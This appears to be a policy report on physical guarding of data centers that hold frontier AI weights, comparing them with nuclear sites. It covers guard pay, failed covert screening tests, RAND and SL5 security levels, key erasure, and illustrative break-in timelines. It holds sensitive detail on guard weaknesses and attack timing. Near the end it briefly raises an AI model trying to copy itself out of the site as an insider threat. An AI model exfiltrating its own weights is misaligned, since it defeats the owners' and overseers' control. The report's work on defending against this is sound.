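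The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized the decision within days. Lyman, who works there, calls the move to company-run exercises "legally dubious". The law requires the NRC to conduct evaluations that include mock attacks, and observing a company's exercise might satisfy that wording. The law also lets the NRC decide which safeguards against conflicts of interest are necessary, so a court could plausibly side with either party.

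The practical objection is stronger. The NRC's staff list three main safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser gear, and scenarios that the NRC writes. They say exercises run by companies have none of these. The commissioners told staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's attackers and laser gear, and to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. With one exercise per plant every three years, a decline could take a long time to detect.

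If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal becomes final, independent testing will matter more, because plants will have fewer fixed rules and will have to rely more on tests to show that their guards are good enough. The plan due in 2028 could keep those tests fairly independent at modest cost if the NRC chose the target and date, supplied the laser gear, and brought in mock attackers who don't work for the plant's owner or its guard company.

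## How commercial data centers are guarded today

Commercial data centers in the United States do not have to prepare for an attacker defined by a government agency, as reactors and weapons sites do. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the owners, many of them large technology companies, decide what physical protection the buildings get, and the Trump administration had not indicated it wanted security rules specific to data centers. Most owners hire guards who control entry and call the police if there is trouble.

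### What the guards do

The typical data center guard works for a security company and is unarmed. Allied Universal's *Security Officer Data Center*, a 2026 job advertisement for a technology site in Englewood, Colorado, offers $21.88 an hour for an unarmed officer with two years' experience. The officer checks that visitors and contractors have permission to enter, records deliveries, and patrols the grounds and equipment areas. The officer also responds to alarms and refers serious problems to the site's managers or the emergency services.

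The advertised schedule has two overnight shifts early in the week and three afternoon shifts from Friday to Sunday. Officers on this schedule have to change their sleeping hours twice a week, which probably makes it harder to stay alert overnight.

Each post has written instructions, called post orders, that cover matters such as whom to admit, when to patrol and whom to call. In another advertisement, reproduced in Jobright's *Security Officer*, Allied Universal tells guards to "observe and report" unusual activity and to help calm conflicts. A guard who sees an intruder usually keeps him in view from a safe distance, calls for help and writes down what happened. This protects the guard from injury and the employer from lawsuits, since private guards have few legal powers to use force. But an intruder who ignores the guard can keep going until he meets a locked door or the police.

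Large operators add many layers of access control. At its data centers, Microsoft keeps a supervisor in the control room at all times. When a door alarm sounds, the system brings up live video, and the supervisor can tell the responding officer what is happening. People pass through a metal detector when they enter and leave the server floor, and cameras cover the front and back of every rack. A Microsoft employee or an approved substitute escorts each visitor, and control room staff also watch. Guards need both a badge and a PIN to take a key from the electronic cabinet, so there is a record if a guard misuses a key.

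According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, server room alarms at Amazon's cloud business go to security operations centers that run around the clock and support local teams remotely. Amazon also employs people to supervise its guard contractors. Business Insider's *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026) found one such job in Oregon, which paid $24 to $42 an hour and involved managing security vendors and training workers.

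Commercial data centers may detect intruders very well, but their guards' probability of neutralization against armed attackers is close to zero, and more cameras can't make up for that. The same guards may be quite effective against a lone thief who runs away when someone shouts.

### Pay, turnover and vetting

The United States had about 1.26 million security guards in 2024, and 59% of them worked for guard companies and similar firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*. Their median pay in May 2024 was $38,370 a year, compared with $49,500 for all workers. The median at guard companies and similar firms was $37,530. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives a 2025 median for all guards of $38,020 a year, or $18.28 an hour.

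The Englewood job pays about 20% more than that median, but one advertisement doesn't show that data centers generally pay well. An earlier Allied Universal advertisement for a data center guard offered $17, while a dispatcher's job in Sterling, Virginia, that required data center experience offered $28.50. At each of the six nuclear weapons sites GAO studied, the top rate for armed officers in 2008 was at least $22.64. The Englewood guard would earn less than that in 2026, even before adjusting for inflation.

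Turnover matters at a badge desk because a guard who started last week doesn't know who normally works in the building. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 162,300 openings a year for guards and casino surveillance officers, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is about 13% of the 1.27 million jobs. The figure leaves out guards who move from one security company to another, so turnover at a data center is probably higher.

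Guards also need little training to start. Many states recommend about 8 hours before the first assignment, another 8 to 16 hours on the job, and 8 hours a year after that. The shortest basic course GAO found at a weapons site lasted nine weeks, or about 360 hours at 40 hours a week. A data center owner can require more training in the contract. Microsoft describes its officers' training as rigorous.

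State licensing checks are stricter for armed guards than for unarmed ones, and usually include fingerprints. In its Englewood advertisement, Allied Universal requires a background investigation and a drug test, as far as the law allows, and says it will consider applicants with criminal histories where the law permits. That hiring policy is reasonable for many jobs, but these checks are far less thorough than the clearance and yearly review of an officer who guards nuclear weapons.

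### How contract guards perform in covert tests

Data center owners don't normally publish tests of their guards. The best outside evidence comes from US federal buildings, where the Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees about 13,000 contract guards. They cost almost $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2024, or roughly $130,000 per guard including the guard companies' overhead and profit, so a small budget alone would not explain poor test results.

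In early 2024, GAO investigators tried to enter 14 buildings with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife hidden in a bag. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that guards missed the item in 13 of 27 tests (48%). GAO rated 11 of the 14 buildings as high-risk.

GAO's 27 tests are too few to give a precise failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 68%. GAO also chose the buildings deliberately, so the results can't be generalized to all federal buildings. FPS had also run its own covert tests from 2020 through 2023. GAO excluded 41 of the 529 records because they were unclear or didn't describe a real test. In the remaining 488, guards also missed the item about half the time.

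This may be an improvement on 2010, when GAO reported that guards had found the item in 18 of 53 FPS tests, or 34%, though the tests may not have been equally difficult. The guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years, and GAO credits them with stopping three armed attacks, including a 2019 shooting at a federal building in Dallas.

FPS has had trouble learning from the failures. Its staff gave "human factor" as the reason in more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, even when their own descriptions pointed to faulty equipment or a badly done second search. More training in reading X-ray images doesn't fix faulty equipment. FPS also couldn't reliably check remotely whether a qualified guard was at each post, because the computer system it deployed for this in 2018 didn't work well enough to replace paper records.

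When the tests became public, GAO (2024) said that FPS was increasing training and analyzing the causes of failure. In 2025, GAO made four recommendations. The department agreed with all of them, but all were still open after an update in May 2026. For example, FPS had sent a memo promising to analyze its test data, but GAO noted that the memo didn't specify how this would be done or who would do it.

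The department's inspector general also criticized its oversight of contract guards. In Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024), an official replied that "deficient post visits" made up less than 1% of all visits. That may be true, but a guard who is at his post with valid papers can still miss a baton in a bag.

The failure rate doesn't carry over directly to data centers. GAO tested buildings that the public visits, where guards search strangers' bags all day. Data centers have fewer visitors, and staff usually know their names in advance and may expect them to carry tools. Guards there mainly have to notice a false work order, a borrowed badge or an unapproved storage device. A metal detector may help find a storage device, but a drive is much smaller than a baton and looks like ordinary equipment.

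Some of the causes probably apply to data centers too. The 750,000 items work out to about 14 per guard per year, and a data center guard may find even fewer, which makes it harder to stay attentive. Federal agencies and data centers also rely on contractors to hire and train guards, so they have to test the guards themselves to know how good they are. A data center that has never done so has no good reason to assume its guards would pass more than half of the tests.

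### How much owners spend

*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, October 2025), a Security Industry Association paper, reports that physical security receives 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centers, and sometimes less than 1% when major companies build at scale. An older rule of thumb was 1% to 1.5%.

The association represents companies that sell security products, sponsors supported the paper, and Dunton is a managing partner at a security firm. All of them benefit if owners decide to spend more on security. The paper draws on the views of people in the industry and cites no survey for its percentages, so the percentages are best treated as trade estimates.

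Spending a small percentage of construction costs on security also doesn't prove that a building is poorly protected. Power and cooling equipment is so expensive that even a large sum for fences and cameras is a small share of the total. NNSA's entire security request is a little under 5% of its weapons budget, though that is a yearly budget and includes guards. The data center percentages cover only construction, so they exclude guards' wages and the servers, which may cost more than the building at an AI site.

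The paper's examples of bad design are more persuasive than its percentages. For example, builders mount cameras 18 feet up and expect them to recognize faces. Fences and sensors may not be working when the first servers go live, so owners must rely on temporary measures. Dunton says owners often cut security first when money is tight, but that data centers cut it less often than other industries because cuts can cause trouble with auditors.

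Dunton gives reducing reliance on guards at the site as a main reason for buying new security technology, and wages help explain why. At $21.88 an hour, staffing one post around the clock costs about $192,000 a year in wages alone. Over 20 years at 5% interest, the wages for four such posts have a present value of about $9.6 million, close to the $10 million that a 1% security budget would provide for a $1 billion building. Software that lets one person watch several buildings can therefore pay for itself, but it leaves fewer people on site to respond.

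Customers told Dunton that AI video analysis had cut nuisance alarms by as much as 90%. This is only useful if the software doesn't also discard real alarms, and the paper doesn't report how often it does. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026), David Fortune, who works in data center security, said he had seen little AI protecting data centers and was "still not sold" when asked which tools save guards time.

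### Rising demand and construction sites

Job postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020, Business Insider reported, using data from the jobs site Indeed. The postings are for engineers and managers as well as guards. One at CoreWeave, a cloud company, offered a base salary of $143,000 to $191,000 for evaluating sites and setting standards. Building more data centers would also increase postings, so the figure doesn't show that each site has more guards.

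Other evidence comes from people who sell security. An executive at Salute, which provides data centers with guards and other services, told Bloomberg Government that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. Eddie Sorrells, who runs a guard company, told Business Insider that sites now face espionage, drones, unrest and activism as well as theft. Drones did hit AWS data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, causing temporary outages. But inquiries don't always lead to contracts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects almost no growth in the total number of US guards between 2024 and 2034.

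Construction is a more immediate problem for guards, because owners often open one part of a site while builders are still working on the next. Speakers on the SecurityInfoWatch panel said that some sites have 5,000 to 7,000 workers, that there may not be enough guards, and that badges sometimes stay active after a worker has left. Most of the speakers work for companies that supply or install security equipment, but these are ordinary problems that an owner can check for.

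Suppose a site has 6,000 construction workers and each stays for six months. It has to cancel about 12,000 badges a year, and if it misses 1% of them, 120 former workers a year leave with a badge that still works. The guard at the gate can't catch this, because the system will show the badge as valid. Badges that expire every week would fix most of the problem without extra guards.

### What auditors check

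Customers usually can't inspect a data center's security, so they rely on outside audits. Two common ones are SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls, and certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both cover physical access. Auditors look for evidence that only authorized people can enter, that the company revokes access when people leave their jobs, and that someone monitors the premises. Guards are one way to meet these requirements, along with locks, alarms and cameras.

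Neither standard sets a minimum number of guards, requires guards to carry weapons, or describes an armed group that the site must be able to defeat. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, so it can decide that an armed attack is too unlikely to plan for and still be certified.

AWS says that, depending on the audit, outside auditors may review camera footage, watch entrances and hallways, test electronic locks and examine equipment. These checks are useful, and roughly comparable to a limited-scope test at a nuclear site, but they can miss problems. For example, if 1% of former workers' badges still open doors, an auditor who checks 25 of those workers' badges at random has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong.

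### The operators' case for unarmed guards

For most data centers, unarmed guards are a sensible choice. The usual dangers are theft, trespass and mistakes, and the SecurityInfoWatch panel considered human error the main risk. Arming guards doesn't prevent errors such as a technician unplugging the wrong machine. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as the biggest risk, but that category is too broad to show how many worried about armed attackers.

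The likely losses are also limited. Google encrypts the data it stores, so someone who steals a drive without the keys gets little more than the hardware. AWS moves traffic to other sites when one fails. Replacing stolen servers costs money, but, like the gold in the earlier example, they are heavy, can be insured, and pose no danger to people nearby.

Armed guards would be hard to justify on these losses alone, and they would not have stopped the drones that hit AWS. At the earlier illustrative rate, six round-the-clock armed posts cost about $3.5 million a year. To pay for themselves, they would have to prevent a $35 million loss every ten years that unarmed guards and police could not have prevented. They would also add the risk that a guard shoots someone by mistake at a site full of contractors carrying tools.

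The operators' case is weaker where police are far away or many other services depend on the building. Panelists said two-thirds of data centers are being built in remote locations. Companies may expect to switch to another site after an attack, but Bloomberg Government reported that they have had few chances to practice this under real conditions. Some former officials and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that security might need to move closer to that of nuclear plants. That would be excessive for a building that only hosts shopping websites. But the operators' argument assumes that the owner can replace what it loses, so it doesn't cover a site where one stolen copy of the data could do lasting harm.

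### Comparison with nuclear sites

The data center column describes the usual arrangement, and some owners do more.

| | Commercial data center | Power reactor | DOE weapons site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the site must defeat | Whatever the owner chooses | The NRC's design basis threat | DOE's design basis threat |
| Guards' employer | Usually a security company | The power company or a contractor | Usually a private contractor |
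| Weapons | Usually none | Firearms, including machine guns with NRC approval | Firearms, including automatic weapons |
| Job during an armed attack | Report it and call the police | Prevent sabotage of the reactor and spent fuel | Keep attackers from the material or from leaving with it, as the site's plan requires |
| Minimum armed responders | None | Ten, though the NRC has proposed dropping this | Set by the site's plan |
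| Initial training | Often 8 hours before starting and 8 to 16 on the job | Exams, shooting tests and at least 40 hours on the job for officers who defend the plant | A basic course of 9 to 16 weeks at the sites GAO studied, then training for the site's posts |
| Vetting | Background check and often a drug test at hiring | Background check, psychological assessment, observation at work and random drug tests | For officers guarding weapons or Category I material, a Q clearance and yearly reliability review |
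| Outside testing | Audits of access controls | A mock attack at least every three years | Mock attacks by a separate DOE office |

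## What guard force a site holding frontier model weights would need

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time, and its weights are the numbers set during training. RAND (2024) warns that anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. A thief would need computers to run the model but wouldn't have to repeat the training.

A thief can also copy weights and leave the original behind, so counting the drives afterwards, as guards would count uranium, may show nothing missing. Containment fails as soon as one copy leaves the site, and retaking the server hall doesn't bring that copy back.

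How fast someone can send out a copy of the weights depends on the connection. The table shows how long it takes to send one terabyte. RAND says some frontier models are already at least that large.

| Connection | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| Fiber link at 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Attackers' own radio link at 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| Links that can carry only 5% of the weights per year | 20 years |

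The last row follows RAND's suggestion that a high-security site use hardware to limit everything it sends out. RAND also advises planners to assume that thieves need only a tenth of the data or less, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. That would divide every time in the table by at least ten.

Such a limit makes weights more like gold, because thieves have to carry them out or bring a transmitter. Officers who hold the gate for an hour can then help stop the theft. But the limit doesn't protect the keys that decrypt the weights. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to read out over the phone, and thieves who already have an encrypted copy of the weights need only the key.

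### Erasing the keys

Even RAND's second security level requires a company to encrypt stored weights with strong keys. Unlike a uranium store, a site holding encrypted weights can make them useless to a thief within seconds of an alarm by erasing the keys.

The most detailed plan for such a site comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels. Under the draft, AI chips should detect tampering and may respond by erasing sensitive data.

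If the model is running, the site must clear the chips' memory as well as erase the keys, because the chips have to hold unencrypted data while they compute. Cutting the power may not clear the memory at once, and RAND cites research on recovering encryption keys from the memory of computers that have just lost power. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn that badly cleared graphics memory can expose one user's data to the next.

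The keys must also have no forgotten duplicates. RAND's summary of the fifth level includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any other way to retrieve the keys. The company would then need another copy of the weights elsewhere, under different keys, or erasing the keys could destroy its own model.

False alarms make erasure expensive. If ten false alarms a year look serious enough to trigger erasure, and each erasure costs $1 million in computing time lost while staff reload the model, the site would lose $10 million a year. Guards who can reach a door within a minute and see that the wind blew it open could prevent most of that loss.

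The site also has to decide who can order the keys erased. Requiring two people prevents one disloyal operator from shutting down the site, but it takes longer, and one of the two may be under attack. It seems better to let either alarm operator erase the keys alone and require two people to restore the model, because the site can recover from a wrongful erasure by spending money but can't undo a theft.

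Key erasure doesn't prevent sabotage, because attackers who want to stop a rival's research can smash the machines or trigger the erasure themselves. It also does little against a spy who gets in, attaches a device to a server and leaves without setting off an alarm.

### What the proposals say about guards

RAND grades attackers mainly by their hacking ability. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

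| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Main guarding and access measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly the ordinary guards at cloud companies' data centers |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Guards admit only authorized people and log visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route; frequent searches for intruders, perhaps hourly; regular searches for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly |
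| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Guards and electronic systems on every route; a record of every entry; no phones, laptops or other digital devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Significantly more guarding than SL4; supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections |

RAND's detailed measures for the first four security levels don't specify how many guards a site needs or require them to be armed. The fifth level calls for "significantly more" guards but gives no number. RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so these measures may not be enough against saboteurs.

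The third level requires the AI company to guard the machines itself or hire a high-end security firm, rather than leave the job to the building's owner. The company must also hire testers to try to get in. Those tests could catch a guard who accepts a false work order, but they wouldn't show whether the guards could stop an armed team.

Thiergart and colleagues go further on the building, basing their requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The protected rooms, called Red Zones, need solid walls, motion sensors, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorized person in. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers seem closer to material in the open. In the earlier rural example, the first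 patrol car took 21 minutes, so police alone could meet neither limit.

Their draft, version 0.1, doesn't specify whether the person who responds must be armed. It also sets no number of guards and no design basis threat for them, and its appendix of open questions doesn't list either issue. It does describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. That description helps an engineer design a network, but a guard commander needs to know how many people might physically attack the site and what they would carry.

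### Vetting the guards and letting them in

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

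This is stricter than the checks on most commercial guards, but the draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and says companies may need the government's help. It leaves open how far companies can monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its building.

Guards who patrol inside a Red Zone would need the highest level of vetting and would have to work in pairs. If a pair spends 20 minutes of every hour searching, the searches take 5,840 officer-hours a year, or the working time of about three officers. That is affordable, but finding and keeping people who can pass the checks may be harder, especially for a security company with high turnover.

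At its fourth security level, RAND recommends controls that prevent even two people acting together from reaching the weights without further approval, which someone in another building could provide. This is a useful addition to the two-person rule, because several insiders acted together in about a third of the crimes that Hoffman and colleagues studied.

The Red Zone rules could hinder an emergency response. If a site applied them literally, police chasing an attacker would need an escort who had passed the highest checks. The draft also bans wireless devices in these rooms and requires shielding that blocks radio signals, so officers couldn't use their radios there. The site would need wired phones, a procedure for emergency entry, and a thorough search afterwards, because a spy could start a small fire and come in with the firefighters.

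Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and Guo and Tomlinson say the same of AI agents, which act with some independence. A guard at the gate can't stop a model from sending out data, but the site can keep its door locks, cameras and alarms on a network the models can't reach, so that a model can't open a door for someone.

### What the government has left open

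Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment in their draft and leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, and personnel to a "correlative initiative". They also say no established standards exist specifically for AI data center security. A company that followed their draft would still have to decide how many guards to hire.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that would run finished models but not train them. Its partitioned systems would include data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says companies could build such sites now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered the fifth level out of reach. The new design reaches that level by accepting fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response.

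Those restrictions would make the guards' work easier. If the software rarely changes, fewer engineers need to enter, and guards have fewer people to search and escort. A training site is harder to protect because it has more staff and equipment, and sometimes builders are still working next door.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. That is a tight schedule for guards, because DOE's basic course took up to 16 weeks at the sites GAO studied, which could leave about 10 weeks to recruit and vet everyone. A company that might need an armed force would have to hire its commanders and instructors early and build the firing positions when it builds the walls.

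### The drone strikes of 2026

More guards would not have prevented the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 or on the Yandex data center in Russia in October. No attacker came to the sites in person, and rifles are a poor defense against drones. In the United States, private guards also cannot legally disable a drone.

A site can put nets over its cooling equipment, keep spare transformers and run backup systems elsewhere, but stopping a military drone is a job for air defenses.

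Backups are harder to arrange for highly protected weights. Amazon can move its customers' work to another site when one fails. Under the SL5 draft, each area that holds the most sensitive weights must be in a single building, with no direct network link to similar areas elsewhere, so a company storing such weights would need a second copy already in place and a second set of guards to protect it.

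After a strike, guards have to get people out, then control who comes in while walls are open and repair crews are arriving. Erasing the keys at the damaged site would make this period much less risky, as long as the other copy is safe.

### A break-in with and without key erasure

Suppose armed attackers climb the fence of a site with unarmed guards. They plan to steal the drives and the hardware that stores the encryption keys, and they hope to break open that hardware later. The times are illustrative.

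| Seconds after the fence alarm | Attackers | Without key erasure | With key erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Cutting into the building | Operator confirms the attack and calls the police | Operator also orders the erasure |
| 100 | Inside the building | Guards retreat behind locked doors | Guards retreat; keys and chip memory are gone |
| 270 | Through the Red Zone entrance | Nobody can stop them | Nobody can stop them |
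| 390 | At the open racks | Keys and weights are within reach | Only encrypted data is left |
| 720 | Back over the fence | They may be able to read the weights | They have nothing they can read |
| 1,260 | Gone | First patrol car arrives nine minutes late | Police are just as late, but the weights are safe |

The operator has 290 seconds to spare, and could hesitate for four minutes and still erase the keys before the attackers open the racks.

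Armed responders who took 240 seconds would reach the Red Zone entrance 30 seconds before the attackers got through it. Responders who took the full five minutes the SL5 draft allows would get there 30 seconds too late, but 90 seconds before the attackers had opened the racks. Responders who took 15 minutes would arrive three minutes after the attackers had left.

The next table compares the two defenses. It assumes that the site detects the attack early 95% of the time. After detection, armed officers arrive in time and win in 72% of cases. The operator orders the erasure in time in 98% of cases, and the erasure then works 97% of the time. The table also assumes that attackers who get past the defenses extract the keys.

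| Defense | Chance that thieves get usable weights |
|---|---|
| Armed force only | 32% |
| Key erasure only | 10% |
| Key erasure, with detection raised to 99% | 6% |
| Key erasure and armed force | 6% |
| Key erasure and armed force, with detection raised to 99% | 2% |

Once the site can erase its keys, better sensors help about as much as adding the whole armed force. Most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that nobody notices in time for the officers to respond or the operator to erase the keys. Having both responses could help less than the table suggests, because a power failure or a disloyal operator could disable the alarm and the erasure together.

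Against saboteurs, key erasure would save none of the machines, but armed officers could still stop attackers at the Red Zone entrance. The officers couldn't protect everything, because saboteurs could reach cooling equipment in the yard within 40 seconds.

### Four ways to guard the site

The figures below are illustrative. Every option includes six unarmed posts for gates, patrols and alarm screens. These posts need about 29 people and cost $1.2 million a year in wages at the rate in the Englewood advertisement. The second option adds six armed posts at the earlier rate of $120,000 per officer. The third adds twelve armed posts, enough for six officers at each of two halls. The fourth assumes the host's force adds four. The last two use NNSA's average of $300,000 per officer, which includes training, weapons and vehicles.

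| Option | Threat it could defeat | People | Cost per year | Power to use force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed guards, with police on call | Trespassers and thieves who run when someone sees them | 29 | $1.2 million | Citizen's arrest and self-defense |
| Armed responders on the company's staff | A few armed criminals, if the doors hold | 58 | $4.7 million | State law, which mostly allows deadly force only to protect people |
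| Denial force on the DOE model | A trained assault team of the size in the plan | 88 | $19 million | The same state law, unless Congress changes it |
| Site on a military base or DOE land | A trained assault team, if the host's officers are close enough | 49 | $7 million | Depends on the host and on who owns the equipment |

The first option can still protect the weights from a raid if the key erasure works, but it leaves the staff and machines undefended until the police arrive. Guards who know they only have to raise the alarm and get behind a locked door may be safer than guards with pistols who feel they have to fight.

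The company's own armed responders could give the operator more time by holding the Red Zone entrance. They would also report to the same manager as the people who repair the alarms, an arrangement the Y-12 plant lacked before its break-in. But six officers could lose to a well-prepared team of attackers, particularly if only three of the six can open fire at first.

A private company could build the third kind of force, but couldn't give it DOE's legal powers or the machine guns that the NRC can allow at reactors. Even DOE's rules wouldn't let officers shoot a thief just to stop a drive from leaving, since they don't allow shooting just to protect classified information. Congress would have to decide whether some weights are dangerous enough to treat like nuclear material. Such a law would be hard to write because a guard can't tell whether a drive holds a frontier model or something else.

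The fourth option is now a real possibility. In July 2025, DOE chose land at Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River for AI data centers that private companies would build. Being on DOE land doesn't settle who guards them, because DOE's officers have federal powers to protect government property, and a private company's servers on leased land may not qualify. The leases need to specify who guards each building, who commands during an attack and who pays.

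The nearest armed team may also be too far away. If it is five kilometers away and averages 60 kilometers an hour, the drive takes 300 seconds. With a minute to confirm the alarm and another to get to the vehicles, the team would arrive at 420 seconds, after the attackers in the timeline had opened the racks. The team may also not be free to leave, because the attack on the data center could be a diversion from an attack on a uranium store. The host would therefore need extra officers near the new building.

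A military base may have one legal advantage, because Defense Department rules allow guards to use deadly force to protect assets that the department has designated as vital to national security. It is unclear whether the department would designate a private company's weights, and a company might not want soldiers to control access to its main product.

### Is a heavy force worth the money?

The argument for a heavy force is that an owner can't recover a stolen frontier model, and the theft could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. The owner of a $10 billion site could also afford the force, since $19 million a year is about 0.2% of what the site cost.

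A stronger reason is that the built-in protections of today's AI chips may not withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that the chips' makers don't claim they do. A skilled attacker with physical access to a running machine might be able to extract the weights despite the encryption. Chip companies may need years to fix this, but a site can hire guards much sooner. Until better chips arrive, the encryption depends partly on keeping attackers away from the machines.

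An armed raid still seems an unlikely way for a capable state to steal weights. It would risk a war, and everyone would know about it. Bribing an engineer or hacking a supplier would cost less and might go unnoticed for years. Terrorists and criminals are more likely to attack openly but may find it harder to use a model that needs many expensive chips.

A larger force also includes more potential insiders, though the site can limit this risk by keeping most officers out of the Red Zones.

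The other side would rather spend the money on encryption and insider controls. The $17.5 million a year for the denial force's twelve armed posts could pay 35 security engineers $500,000 each. They could test the key erasure, tighten the limits on outgoing data and reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, which RAND suggests capping at 20 for its third security level. These measures work against spies and hackers as well as raiders, and the break-in example shows they may protect weights better than armed guards do.

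This argument is right about theft but has two gaps. RAND warns that stronger protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, and a site with perfect encryption could still lose its machines or its staff to an armed team. A site also can't buy every technical fix today, because chip designers have to include some of them before manufacturing begins.

Attackers may also go after people away from the site, as the Northern Bank robbers did. RAND's fifth level includes protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. But giving each of 20 people one bodyguard around the clock would take about 97 guards, more than the whole denial force in the table. A cheaper defense is to make coercion useless by requiring a one-day delay and approval from someone in another place before anyone can copy the weights.

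For a site where theft is the main concern, the best starting point is probably the second option plus key erasure. The site would have well-vetted unarmed guards who search in pairs, two alarm operators in separate rooms, and about six armed officers close to the Red Zone entrance. The officers would hold that entrance until the keys are erased and then protect the staff. They wouldn't need to chase thieves who have only encrypted drives.

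The site would have a better reason to pay for a denial force if its chips couldn't withstand physical attack, if it couldn't erase its keys without losing its only copy, or if losing the machines would be a national emergency. It would first need a design basis threat for its guards, which should specify how many attackers the company must be able to stop and which attacks, such as those by military drones, are the government's responsibility. If the company wrote this document alone, it could choose a threat that its existing guards could defeat.

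Key erasure can also be tested far more often than a guard force. It takes 59 successful tests in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a defense fails less than about 5% of the time. At the old rate of two mock attacks every three years, a nuclear plant would need about 88 years to run that many. A data center could do it in little more than a year by erasing dummy keys on a spare rack every week, at random hours and without warning the operators.
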